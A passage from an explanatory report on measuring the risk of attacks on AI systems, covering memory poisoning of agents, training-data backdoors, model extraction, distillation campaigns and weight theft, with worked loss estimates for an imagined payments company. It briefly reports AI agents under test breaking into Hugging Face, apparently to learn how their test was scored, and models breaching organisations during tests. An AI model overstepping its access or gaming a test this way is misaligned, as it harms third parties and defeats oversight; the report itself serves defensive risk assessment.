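The fixed-count result does not seem to apply to retrieval. In the *SilentRetrieval* (2026) experiments, attacks generally became less successful as the collection grew, because each planted document competed with more genuine ones. Human review was an unreliable defence. Reviewers flagged 56.7% of the documents from an older attack as suspicious, but only 14.7% of those from the paper's own attack.

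An attack can last longer when an agent keeps notes about its users between conversations, as some do, because a planted note can influence many later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into three steps: the assistant stores a false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 tests in which the attacker wanted to influence an agent's actions.

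When a separate program managed the memory, all three steps succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the tests of conversational behaviour, depending on the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a similar average success rate, 50.46%, for a range of memory attacks on two agents. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection.

Measuring only whether an agent stores planted memories can be badly misleading. In one test in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an older model stored about 99% of the planted memories but almost never acted on them, because it consulted only three memories at a time and most were genuine. Attacks succeeded more often when it consulted ten. If the payments company gave its support agent a memory, it would need to test whether the agent stores, retrieves and acts on planted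 memories. It would also have to raise its estimate of the loss per event, since one planted email could then lead to false refunds for months.

### The Risk Measurement Framework

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to combine measures of the damage a poisoning attack does and the effort it requires. Their Risk Measurement Framework follows ISO/IEC 27004, an international standard for measuring information security. Under the standard, an assessor chooses attributes such as accuracy or attack time and records a "base measure" for each. The assessor then combines these into "derived measures" and compares them with decision criteria to produce an indicator, which managers can use to decide what to improve.

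Schröder and Breier tested the framework on a neural network that recognises German road signs. They poisoned half of the training images with a backdoor and compared the results with those of the original network:

| Network | Accuracy | Precision (average) | Recall (average) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original images | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Trained on the poisoned images | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

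Precision is the share of a network's answers of a given type that are correct, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and the F1 score combines the two. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes on a desktop computer, using 9% of the processor and 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier rated the risk "critical".

The published damage score of 4.62 is wrong. The framework subtracts each of the four poisoned values from 1 and adds the results, which gives 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89. Because each value is between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 4. The same calculation for the original network gives 0.22, not the published 0.1. Even a correct total would be hard to interpret, because all four measures reflect the same misclassified signs.

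Schröder and Breier did not produce a single value for effort. They acknowledge that they had no way to combine steps, seconds and computer memory, and no data from other attacks to judge whether 21 steps is a lot. Choosing a backdoor and training a classifier each count as a step. The framework also leaves out the effort of gaining access to half of the training data, which would probably be the hardest part of the attack.

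The experiment used only one, very large amount of poisoned data, so it cannot show the minimum effort needed to cause a given amount of damage, which is one of the paper's main questions. The paper also reports a single accuracy figure after poisoning, so a reader cannot separate the trigger's success rate from the loss of accuracy on clean images. This distinction affects time to detection, because a network that misread 94% of ordinary signs would fail its first routine test, while one that misread only signs with the trigger could stay in use for years.

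Recording damage and effort separately is still sensible. The payments company can do this by plotting the share of targeted payments that pass against the number of false labels, and estimating how many dollars a ring would have to spend to get that many labels accepted.

### Time to detection and time to restore

Correcting poisoned data at its source does not correct a model already trained on it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, where editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Many training sets use periodic copies of Wikipedia, and a copy made during those minutes keeps the false text permanently. In scenario B, deleting a false report from the database does not change the classifier until the company retrains it.

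To measure time to detection, the company can add marked false labels to a separate copy of its data, retrain a copy of the classifier each week and count the days until its monitoring raises an alarm. It should test the classifier on a fixed set of payments whose outcomes the banks have confirmed. If the test payments came from the same fraud reports as the training data, the false labels would also be in the test and the poisoned classifier would appear accurate.

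The exercise should also count false alarms. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work by Leong in which detectors of poisoned memory were accurate in offline tests but almost always raised false alarms when legitimate use followed a similar pattern. Staff would soon ignore such a detector, so the measured time to detection would no longer apply.

A company can restore a clean model only if it has kept a version trained before the poisoning began. If poisoning goes unnoticed for 30 days, about five weekly versions of the classifier will have learned from the false labels. A company that keeps only the last four versions would have no clean one and would have to find and remove the false labels before retraining.

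### The estimate for scenario B

The payments company assumes two poisoning attempts a year. Each has a 20% chance of getting enough false labels into the training set, and those labels then have a 50% chance of taking effect:

2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 loss events a year

In FAIR's terms, the threat event frequency is 2 and the susceptibility is 10%. The 20% applies to a whole campaign and is not the share of false reports that pass the company's checks. If one false report in five passed and the ring needed 250 labels, it could file 1,500 reports and probably succeed.

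The company expects $8,000 a day in extra fraud for 30 days, followed by $60,000 to clean the labels and retrain:

$8,000 × 30 + $60,000 = $300,000 per event

The expected annual loss is 0.2 × $300,000, or $60,000.

The extra $8,000 a day is almost three times the company's usual fraud losses of about $2,700 a day. It could go unnoticed for a month only because many cardholders do not report a fraudulent payment until they check their statements. The calculation also assumes that staff can block the affected payments by hand once they discover the poisoning. If they had to wait five days for a clean classifier, each event would cost another $40,000.

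The $8,000 and the 30 days have to describe the same event because multiplying separate averages can mislead, as with the support agent's small and large refunds. If half of all poisonings cost $2,000 a day for 50 days and the other half cost $14,000 a day for 10 days, the averages are still $8,000 a day and 30 days. Multiplying them gives $240,000, but the average fraud loss is $120,000.

The least certain input is probably the 20% chance of reaching the training set, because the company has never detected an attempt. If the chance is between 5% and 50%, the expected annual loss is between $15,000 and $150,000. The company would narrow that range by filing false reports in a controlled test of its checks, but the test would not show how often a real ring will try.

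## Model theft: measuring the cost of copying and the value lost

Unlike poisoning, theft leaves the classifier unchanged, so the payments company may learn of it only from what the thief does next. In scenario C, a criminal with access to a shop's account copies the classifier by querying it. Another thief might copy the file that contains the weights. These two routes need different measurements because extraction by querying consists of many small requests that each look legitimate, while copying the weights means moving a file that almost nobody should be moving.

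### What extraction costs

To measure extraction, testers buy queries to the model, train a copy on the answers and compare the copy with the original. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the two give the same decision. The share of performance kept is the copy's performance on the original's task divided by the original's performance. If a fraud classifier catches 90% of fraud and its copy catches 81%, the copy keeps 90% of the original's performance.

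A copy can perform as well as the original and still often disagree with it. Two classifiers that each classify 90% of payments correctly will disagree on 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different payments. A rival who wants to sell fraud detection only needs the copy to perform well, but the criminal in scenario C needs it to agree with the original, because a payment that gets past the copy is useful only if it also gets past the original.

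Agreement over all payments can look impressive for no good reason. If the classifier blocks 1% of payments, a program that approves everything agrees with it 99% of the time. The company therefore also measures agreement on the payments that the classifier blocks. These are its invented results, with the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed if the company has a 5% chance of detecting the extraction each day:

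| Queries | Days at 10,000 a day | Agreement, all payments | Agreement, blocked payments | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.1% | 40% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.4% | 70% | 77% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 99.8% | 90% | 36% |

At one cent each, the queries needed for the largest copy would cost $2,000. That would not deter a criminal who expects to make $100,000 from the copy, so the company's main protection is the time the extraction takes.

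The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose a classifier multiplied each of 30 features by a fixed weight, added a constant and reported the exact total. Then 31 well-chosen queries would reveal the whole model, because each query gives one equation and the model has 31 unknowns. An answer of "approved" or "blocked" reveals far less. In 2016 researchers copied simple models behind the prediction services of Amazon and BigML with at most a few thousand queries, helped by the confidence scores that came with the answers. In 2024 another team recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI language models for less than $20, but not the rest of their weights.

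### Distillation campaigns against Claude

A competitor can benefit from a language model without recovering its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor who does it without permission gets a model with some of the same abilities, so the share of the original's performance that the copy keeps matters more than how often the two models give the same answer.

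Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Accused company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised accounts, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
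| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs in the infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

These are Anthropic's own claims. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because the post describes the kinds of evidence but does not include the records. Anthropic also has a political interest in the claims, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as an argument for them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that American companies such as OpenAI had not explained their accusations in as much detail.

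If the figures are right, each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so monitoring each account separately could easily miss such a campaign. Anthropic reports that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The company's detection tools therefore look for coordinated behaviour across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times.

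The chance of detecting an attack before it is complete is harder to judge from these cases. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But early detection reduces the loss only if the defender can also cut off access. The campaign still reached 13 million exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

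The number of exchanges also measures the thief's effort, not how much the thief's model improved. Anthropic asserts that the accused companies' progress depends significantly on capabilities taken from American models, but the post includes no test of how much the exchanges improved any model. An assessor therefore cannot use the post to estimate how many exchanges a copy would need to reach, say, 80% of Claude's performance.

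ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a September news report, says Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. That is more than nine times the February total, but better detection could explain part of the increase. Some of the accused companies also reportedly bought transcripts of Claude's conversations from resellers. A company that trains only on such transcripts sends no queries of its own, so monitoring its accounts would not reveal the copying.

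In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Applied to 16 million exchanges, a 90% reduction would leave 1.6 million and a 99% reduction would leave 160,000, which is still about the size of the campaign attributed to DeepSeek. Cutting the data also doesn't reduce the quality of a copy in proportion. In the payments company's test, a thief with 75% fewer queries still gets 70% agreement on blocked payments instead of 90%.

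### Theft of weights

A company can estimate its exposure to weight theft without staging a theft. It starts by counting the copies of the weights, and the people and programs that can read each copy. The count may be higher than managers expect. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI developers' weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

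RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to selected outsiders, so the thief did not need to break into the developer's systems. Known cases are a poor guide to the total, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

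The next measurement is how much data can leave the system and how fast. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. Through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, one terabyte takes almost 12 days to leave, which gives staff time to notice. At 100 megabytes a second, it takes less than three hours. Even the slower limit would hardly protect the payments company's classifier. If its file is 50 megabytes, it could leave in 50 seconds, so the company has to rely on restricting access.

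### RAND's security levels

To show which attackers the defences could stop, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the same RAND report, sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which a system reaches if it can probably stop most operations by attackers in that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation |
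|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

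Nevo and colleagues drew on interviews with 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. For each security level (SL), they list the minimum protections a system would probably need. SL2 includes multifactor authentication and a review by outside testers but does not cover insiders. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and a limit on the number of queries from the same credentials. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output speed. In 2024 they judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers.

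RAND has since extended the scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five classes of attacker but renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. It adds ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make a model good. A developer could reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks attackers mostly want the weights. Insights are harder to protect because an employee can reveal one in conversation, which limits on data transfer can't prevent. The payments company has the same problem with its list of features that best predict fraud.

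Other work focuses on SL5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it in the United States.

### From a level to a probability

A security level is an ordinal judgement, like the colours of a risk matrix. The levels are based on classes of attacker whose budgets rise unevenly, by a factor of 10 from the first class to the second and 100 from the second to the third. A level also does not measure how often attacks occur, so an organisation cannot use a rating such as SL3 as an input to a loss estimate.

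Nevo and colleagues score how likely one operation by each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. For crime syndicates and insiders, deceiving staff scores 5, distillation 2 and model extraction 1.

These scores are still unsuitable for direct use in a loss estimate. They assume an average technology company with only basic security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so treating the highest score as the chance of theft would overstate that chance. Multiplying the scores for successive steps would understate it, because each score already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out the earlier steps.

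The lowest band is also very wide. Nevo and colleagues describe attacks that score 1 as likely infeasible, but the band includes chances of success as different as one in a thousand and one in five. If a successful attack causes a loss of $10 million, the expected loss per attempt is $10,000 at the lower chance and $2 million at the higher.

A better method is to ask experts about the whole theft from the actual system. For each class of attacker, they estimate how many operations to expect in a year and what share would get the weights out. The expected number of thefts is then:

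Thefts a year = Σ (operations a year × chance of success), summed over the classes of attacker

Here are invented estimates for a developer that has reached SL3, leaving out amateurs:

| Attacker | Operations a year | Chance of success | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional opportunists | 2 | 0.5% | 0.010 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | 0.2 | 10% | 0.020 |
| States, standard operation | 0.04 | 50% | 0.020 |
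| States, top-priority operation | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |
| Total | | | 0.059 |

The developer should expect one theft about every 17 years. Suppose that moving to SL4 would cut the four chances of success to 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 80%. The expected number of thefts per year would then fall by about 70%, to 0.018, and the developer could compare that reduction with the cost of the move.

About half of the total comes from the rows for states, which are the least reliable. Nevo and colleagues found that their experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. They also estimate that each leading nation can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but these are spread over targets of every kind, so an estimate of 0.04 for one developer is largely a guess about where it ranks among those targets. Budgets don't resolve this uncertainty either, because a state can cheaply reuse a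 tool it has already developed for breaking into computers, and the full cost of one attack may therefore overstate the cost of the next.

### What a stolen model costs its owner

The easiest figure to find is usually what the owner spent on the model, but it is a poor measure of the loss because the owner still has the model after the theft. If the payments company spent $2 million developing its classifier, it does not lose $2 million when a thief copies it, because the classifier still blocks fraud. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those sums suggest what a thief might save. The owner could lose far less if the thief never competes with it, or far more if the model supports a business worth billions.

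An old development cost can also overstate what a thief saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if computing prices stayed constant, matching the performance of an $80 million training run would cost about $10 million two years later.

An assessor should instead compare the owner's finances with and without the theft. The difference can have several parts:

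- Replacement cost is the price of changing the model so that the copy stops being useful, for example by adding features that the thief has never seen. It is usually much smaller than the original development cost because the data and staff are already there.
- Lost income is the profit from customers who leave for a product built on the copy. It lasts only until the owner's next model makes the copy obsolete. If a developer earns $10 million a month and loses 2% of it for six months, the loss is $1.2 million.
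- Licence value is what the thief would have paid for permission to use the model. It is useful when lost customers are hard to count, but it is an alternative to lost income. A company that licenses a model to a competitor expects to lose some customers, and the fee already compensates for that.
- Legal cost includes investigators, lawyers and any compensation the owner has to pay, minus whatever it recovers from the thief.
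- Help to later manipulation is the extra loss from attacks that the thief prepares on the copy.

For a fraud classifier, the largest part of the loss may be the extra fraud that a copy makes possible. The company can estimate this by comparing its two robustness tests, one with access to the classifier and one without. Suppose a fraud ring tries 160 payments of $100 a day, and having the classifier raises the share that pass from 25% to 50%. The extra fraud is then $4,000 a day. This estimate assumes a perfect copy, so it is probably somewhat too high for a copy that agrees with the classifier on only 90% of blocked payments.

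The company also needs to know how long a copy stays useful. It retrains the classifier every week, so a copy slowly goes out of date. The company can measure how slowly by comparing old versions of the classifier with the current one. If the version from 60 days ago still makes nearly the same decisions on blocked payments, a copy made then would still be a good guide to the current classifier.

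Anthropic's main complaint about distillation is that the resulting models lack safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This concerns harm to others, so it adds to Anthropic's own loss as the model's owner only where it costs the company money.

### The estimate for scenario C

The payments company assumes that a useful copy takes 200,000 queries. At 10,000 a day, the thief needs 20 days. With a 5% chance of detection each day, the chance of finishing is:

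0.95^20 = 36%

The company expects one attempt every two years, or 0.5 a year, which gives:

0.5 × 36% = 0.18 loss events a year

In FAIR's terms, the threat event frequency is 0.5 and the susceptibility is 36%. The cost of each event is $500,000, made up as follows:

| Part of the loss | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extra fraud, $4,000 a day for 60 days | $240,000 |
| Replacing the classifier | $150,000 |
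| Business lost to a rival that buys the copy | $60,000 |
| Investigation and legal cost | $50,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

The expected annual loss is 0.18 × $500,000, or about $90,000. Without the lost business, which the Basel definition may exclude, the figure is about $79,000.

The 36% figure is well above the at most 20% that RAND's experts gave even crime syndicates for model extraction. The two figures need not conflict, because RAND's experts were judging large language models. A fraud classifier is far smaller, and this one gives every shop an exact score.

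A constant 5% daily chance of detection is a strong assumption. Suppose half of all thieves use one account and face a 10% chance each day, while the other half spread their queries over many accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic describes, and are never detected. The average is still 5%, but 56% of attempts now succeed, and the expected annual loss rises to about $140,000. To check which case is more realistic, the company could have testers run the extraction with one account and then with many, without warning the staff who monitor the interface.

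The calculation also assigns no loss to detected attempts, although a thief who loses access on day 15 keeps 150,000 answers. About 42% of attempts end between day 5 and day 20, when the thief has enough answers for a partial copy. If each partial copy cost the company $100,000, the expected annual loss would rise by about $21,000, to roughly $110,000.

Tests can improve the estimates of queries, agreement and detection, but they cannot show how often criminals will try to copy the model. Public incident records help little, because at most nine of the 133 incidents Huwyler classified could be extractions. If attempts occur between once every ten years and once a year, the expected annual loss is between $18,000 and $180,000.

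## Estimating frequency and cost from incidents and expert judgement

Scenario A still has no cost per event, and the yearly number of attacks is still an assumption in all three scenarios. The payments company has to estimate these numbers from records of past incidents and expert judgement. Records of attacks on AI systems are sparse, so it has to rely mostly on judgement.

### What incident and loss data can support

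Three public collections describe individual incidents. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI, ATLAS adds case studies to its catalogue of attack techniques, and the VERIS Community Database covers security incidents of every kind. Other sources record financial losses. ORX, an association of banks, insurers and asset managers, pools its members' operational losses. IBM (2026) publishes a yearly survey of organisations that have had a data breach, and insurers keep records of claims.

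| Source | Who reports | What is missing | Losses in money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public, mostly from news stories | Incidents that never reached the news | Rarely |
| ATLAS case studies | Security researchers and affected companies | Routine attacks that teach nothing new | Rarely |
| VERIS Community Database | Volunteers who code public reports | Undisclosed incidents | Rarely |
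| ORX | Member firms | Other firms' losses, and usually small losses | Yes |
| IBM | Staff of breached organisations, in interviews | Organisations without a breach | Yes, as estimates |
| Insurers' claims | Policyholders seeking payment | Uninsured losses and those below the deductible | Yes |

The public collections are most useful for checking that a list of scenarios is complete. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used 10,037 incidents from the VERIS Community Database to check the kinds of loss in its model of what AI agents could cost. None of the three collections can supply a frequency, because nobody knows how many companies ran similar systems without an incident.

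Reporting bias distorts cost as well as frequency. Suppose a firm has ten loss events in a year, nine costing $20,000 and one costing $1 million, and only the largest reaches the press. The public record then contains one of the ten events, and the average cost appears to be $1 million instead of $118,000. An assessor who takes both frequency and cost from the public record estimates an annual loss of $1 million, close to the true $1.18 million, because the two errors nearly cancel. But an assessor who combines the public cost with the ten events in the firm's own log estimates $10 million.

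Pooled loss data avoid much of this bias because members report events that never became public. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) gives them common definitions. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) bases its analysis of 79 banks on a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion, an average of about €522,000 per event. That average is a poor guide to refund fraud because a few very large losses can dominate it. Costs also change quickly. The banks' total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, while the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

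It is unclear whether anyone can yet identify the AI losses in this pool. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* describes an "AI/ML" flag that a bank can attach to an event of any type. ORX's *Event Type Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2019) mentions guidance on AI and machine learning, added in 2023, but no such flag. When ORX announced flags for its loss data, it named climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risks as examples, but not AI. ORX's *The power of a common language* describes the first round of data under the new categories as still partial. A bank that wants a history of AI losses should therefore ask ORX what members have flagged. Meanwhile, ORX's *AI Scenario Development Handbook* (2024) offers four example scenarios based on subscribers' submissions.

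IBM's 2026 survey covers only organisations that had a breach, 602 of them between March 2025 and February 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Their average cost was $4.99 million. About one in five also reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). The most expensive kind was model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data from a model, at $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection.

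The payments company cannot use "one in five" as a yearly probability, because every organisation in the survey had already had a breach. The share is about 120 organisations, so the average for any single kind of attack is based on even fewer. IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled" and cost $6 million on average, is even less suitable because these were mostly deepfakes and malware, not attacks on AI systems.

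Insurance claims could be the best evidence of cost, because insurers usually check a loss before paying for it. However, Xu and colleagues note that closed claim histories for AI agents do not exist yet, and they tested their pricing method partly on simulated customers. Compulsory reporting will not fill the gap for small losses. Finance Magnates' *EU's First DORA Review* describes the first annual overview of major computer incidents that EU financial firms reported under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A "major" incident must have a high impact on critical or important functions, so a $20,000 refund fraud would probably not qualify.

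### Incidents without an outside attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

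If such an incident costs the developer money, it is an operational loss event under the Basel definition, because an internal process failed to contain the agents. For Hugging Face, the breach was an external event. No outsider had manipulated the agents' inputs, poisoned their training data or stolen a model, so an assessor who counts the incident as an attack on an AI system will overstate the frequency of such attacks. Leaving it out altogether, however, will understate what the developer's AI systems can cost.

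Operational risk managers have not agreed on how to classify AI losses. Risk.net's *Operational risk* page reports that AI risk entered its 2026 poll in fifth place, and that firms are split over whether to treat it as a separate risk or as a driver of other risks. Deloitte finds that prompt injection does not map directly to ORX's top-level categories.

The practical solution is to record what happened separately from the part that AI played. ORX already uses the event type for what triggered the loss and flags for themes that cut across types. The European Banking Authority's new categories work the same way, with attributes that do not depend on the main event type, as ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* explains. A simple yes-or-no AI flag would still mix attacks on AI with attacks by AI, so the payments company records the role of the AI system:

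| Event at the payments company | Event type | Role of AI | Where the loss belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes the support agent pay a false refund | External fraud | Target | Scenario A |
| The support agent misreads a genuine email and refunds the wrong person | Processing error | Source of the failure | Existing assessment of errors |
| An agent under test enters a supplier's system | Failed internal process | Source of the failure | A new scenario, separate from A, B and C |
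| Another company's agent breaks into the payment servers | Outside intrusion | Intruder | Existing assessment of intrusions |

The root-cause rule settles doubtful cases. If investigators find that the agent under test was following instructions planted by an outsider, the event is reclassified as an attack on an AI system. A single campaign counts as one event, even if it involves 700 agents.

### Asking experts for ranges

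An expert who expects "12 campaigns a year" may mean 11 to 13 or 2 to 50. The company therefore asks for a range and for the expert's confidence that the true value lies inside it. The expert also has to know whether the range is for an average or for a single incident. The average cost of a refund fraud might lie between $25,000 and $40,000, while a single fraud could cost anything from $5,000 to $100,000.

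People often give ranges that are too narrow. Calibration training lets them practise on questions with known answers, such as how many fraud reports shops filed last March, and see how often their ranges contain the answer. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the answer. An expert who gets only 12 right needs to give wider ranges. Small differences in score mean little, because a perfectly calibrated expert would get 15 or fewer right about 4% of the time.

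The scores can also determine how much weight each expert gets. Suppose three experts expect 6, 10 and 20 campaigns a year. With equal weights, the average is 12, the figure the company uses for scenario A. If the third expert had scored poorly and received half the weight of each of the others, the average would be 10.4.

When experts disagree, it is better to keep both ranges and simulate some years with each than to average the ends of the ranges, which would hide the disagreement. If one expert expects 1 to 3 campaigns and another 20 to 40, the averaged range is 10.5 to 21.5, which neither of them believes.

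### A method for quantitative AI risk modelling

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed a full procedure around such estimates. It concerns harm that people do with AI, such as criminals who use a language model to write malware. Its numbers therefore do not apply to attacks on AI systems, but its method does. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in its example, and keeps a small set of plausible and representative ones.
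2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate a baseline for each quantity, using historical records to work out what it would be if attackers had no useful AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as scores on a benchmark of hacking tasks, that should affect the estimates.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest the AI could solve. About five tasks of increasing difficulty provide the points for a curve.
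6. Simulate the result. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, calculates the loss and repeats this many times.

Picking one expert at a time keeps that person's estimates together. An expert who expects many weak attackers might also expect little damage from each, so combining that expert's number of attackers with another expert's damage estimate could describe a situation that neither expects.

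For step 5, Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again, and the team combines the second answers. Answering alone first reduces the chance that everyone will follow the most senior person.

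The payments company can adapt this to scenario A. It could use the refund fraud it suffered when people answered the emails as the baseline, and the attack success rate from its test as the indicator. It would then ask, for instance, how many campaigns to expect if 5% of test emails succeeded instead of 1%. The answer would account for how fraudsters would react to a weaker defence, which the test cannot measure.

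Murray and colleagues also tried a check that the company could easily copy. Before sending a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, they falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, although it comes from only one reviewer. The main drawback of the method is that a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

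### Language models in place of experts

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), tested a cheaper source of estimates. It compared nine cybersecurity experts' estimates of how AI would change a ransomware scenario with those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five invented experts.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These differences accumulated, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model's five roles also disagreed less than the humans did, but this may not be real consensus, since all five answers came from the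 same model.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human experts also had problems, and one gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some dissenters were probably overconfident. Questions with known answers would have tested for overconfidence more directly.

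The payments company could use a language model to check its probabilities for obvious mistakes. It should not rely on one to estimate the number of campaigns or the cost of each, where the disagreement was greatest and the company has the least data of its own.

### Updating an estimate with the company's own record

Once the company has an expert's frequency, it can update it each year. The usual method treats the estimate as if it were some extra years of data:

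Updated frequency = (assumed events + observed events) / (assumed years + observed years)

In scenario B, the estimate is 0.2 loss events a year, which could count as one event in five years. After three more years, the updated frequency would be 1 / 8, or 0.125, if there were no poisonings, and 2 / 8, or 0.25, if there were one. Years without incidents lower the estimate but never reduce it to zero, which is sensible because at a true frequency of 0.2 a year, the chance of three years without an event is 55%.

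The more certain the expert is, the larger the number of assumed years. The formula assumes that the expert's uncertainty about the yearly rate follows a gamma distribution and that the number of events each year follows a Poisson distribution. One event in five years corresponds to a 90% range of about 0.01 to 0.6 events a year, and two events in ten years to a narrower range of about 0.04 to 0.47. If the expert assumes two events in ten years, three years without an event would lower the estimate only to 2 / 13, or about 0.15.

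A year with no detected events is weaker evidence of a low frequency if the company could have missed one. If it would notice only half of poisonings, three years without a detection count as a year and a half, and the updated frequency is 1 / 6.5, or 0.15 a year. For model theft, which may leave no trace, the adjustment could be much larger. Years before a major change to the system should also count for less.

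When the experts gave their estimates, they already knew that the company had never detected a poisoning attempt. Updating the figure of 0.2 with data from those years would count them twice, so the company keeps the figure for now and updates it only with data from later years.

### The cost of an event in scenario A

The company's experts estimate that a refund fraud costs at least $5,000, most likely $20,000 and at most $100,000. The low figure is mostly staff time for investigating a few refunds. The most likely figure could be made up of 20 refunds of $500 each and $10,000 of staff time, and the high figure could be made up of 160 such refunds and $20,000 of staff time.

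A PERT distribution turns these three numbers into a smooth curve between the minimum and the maximum, with its peak at the most likely value. Its mean is:

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6 = ($5,000 + $80,000 + $100,000) / 6 = about $30,800

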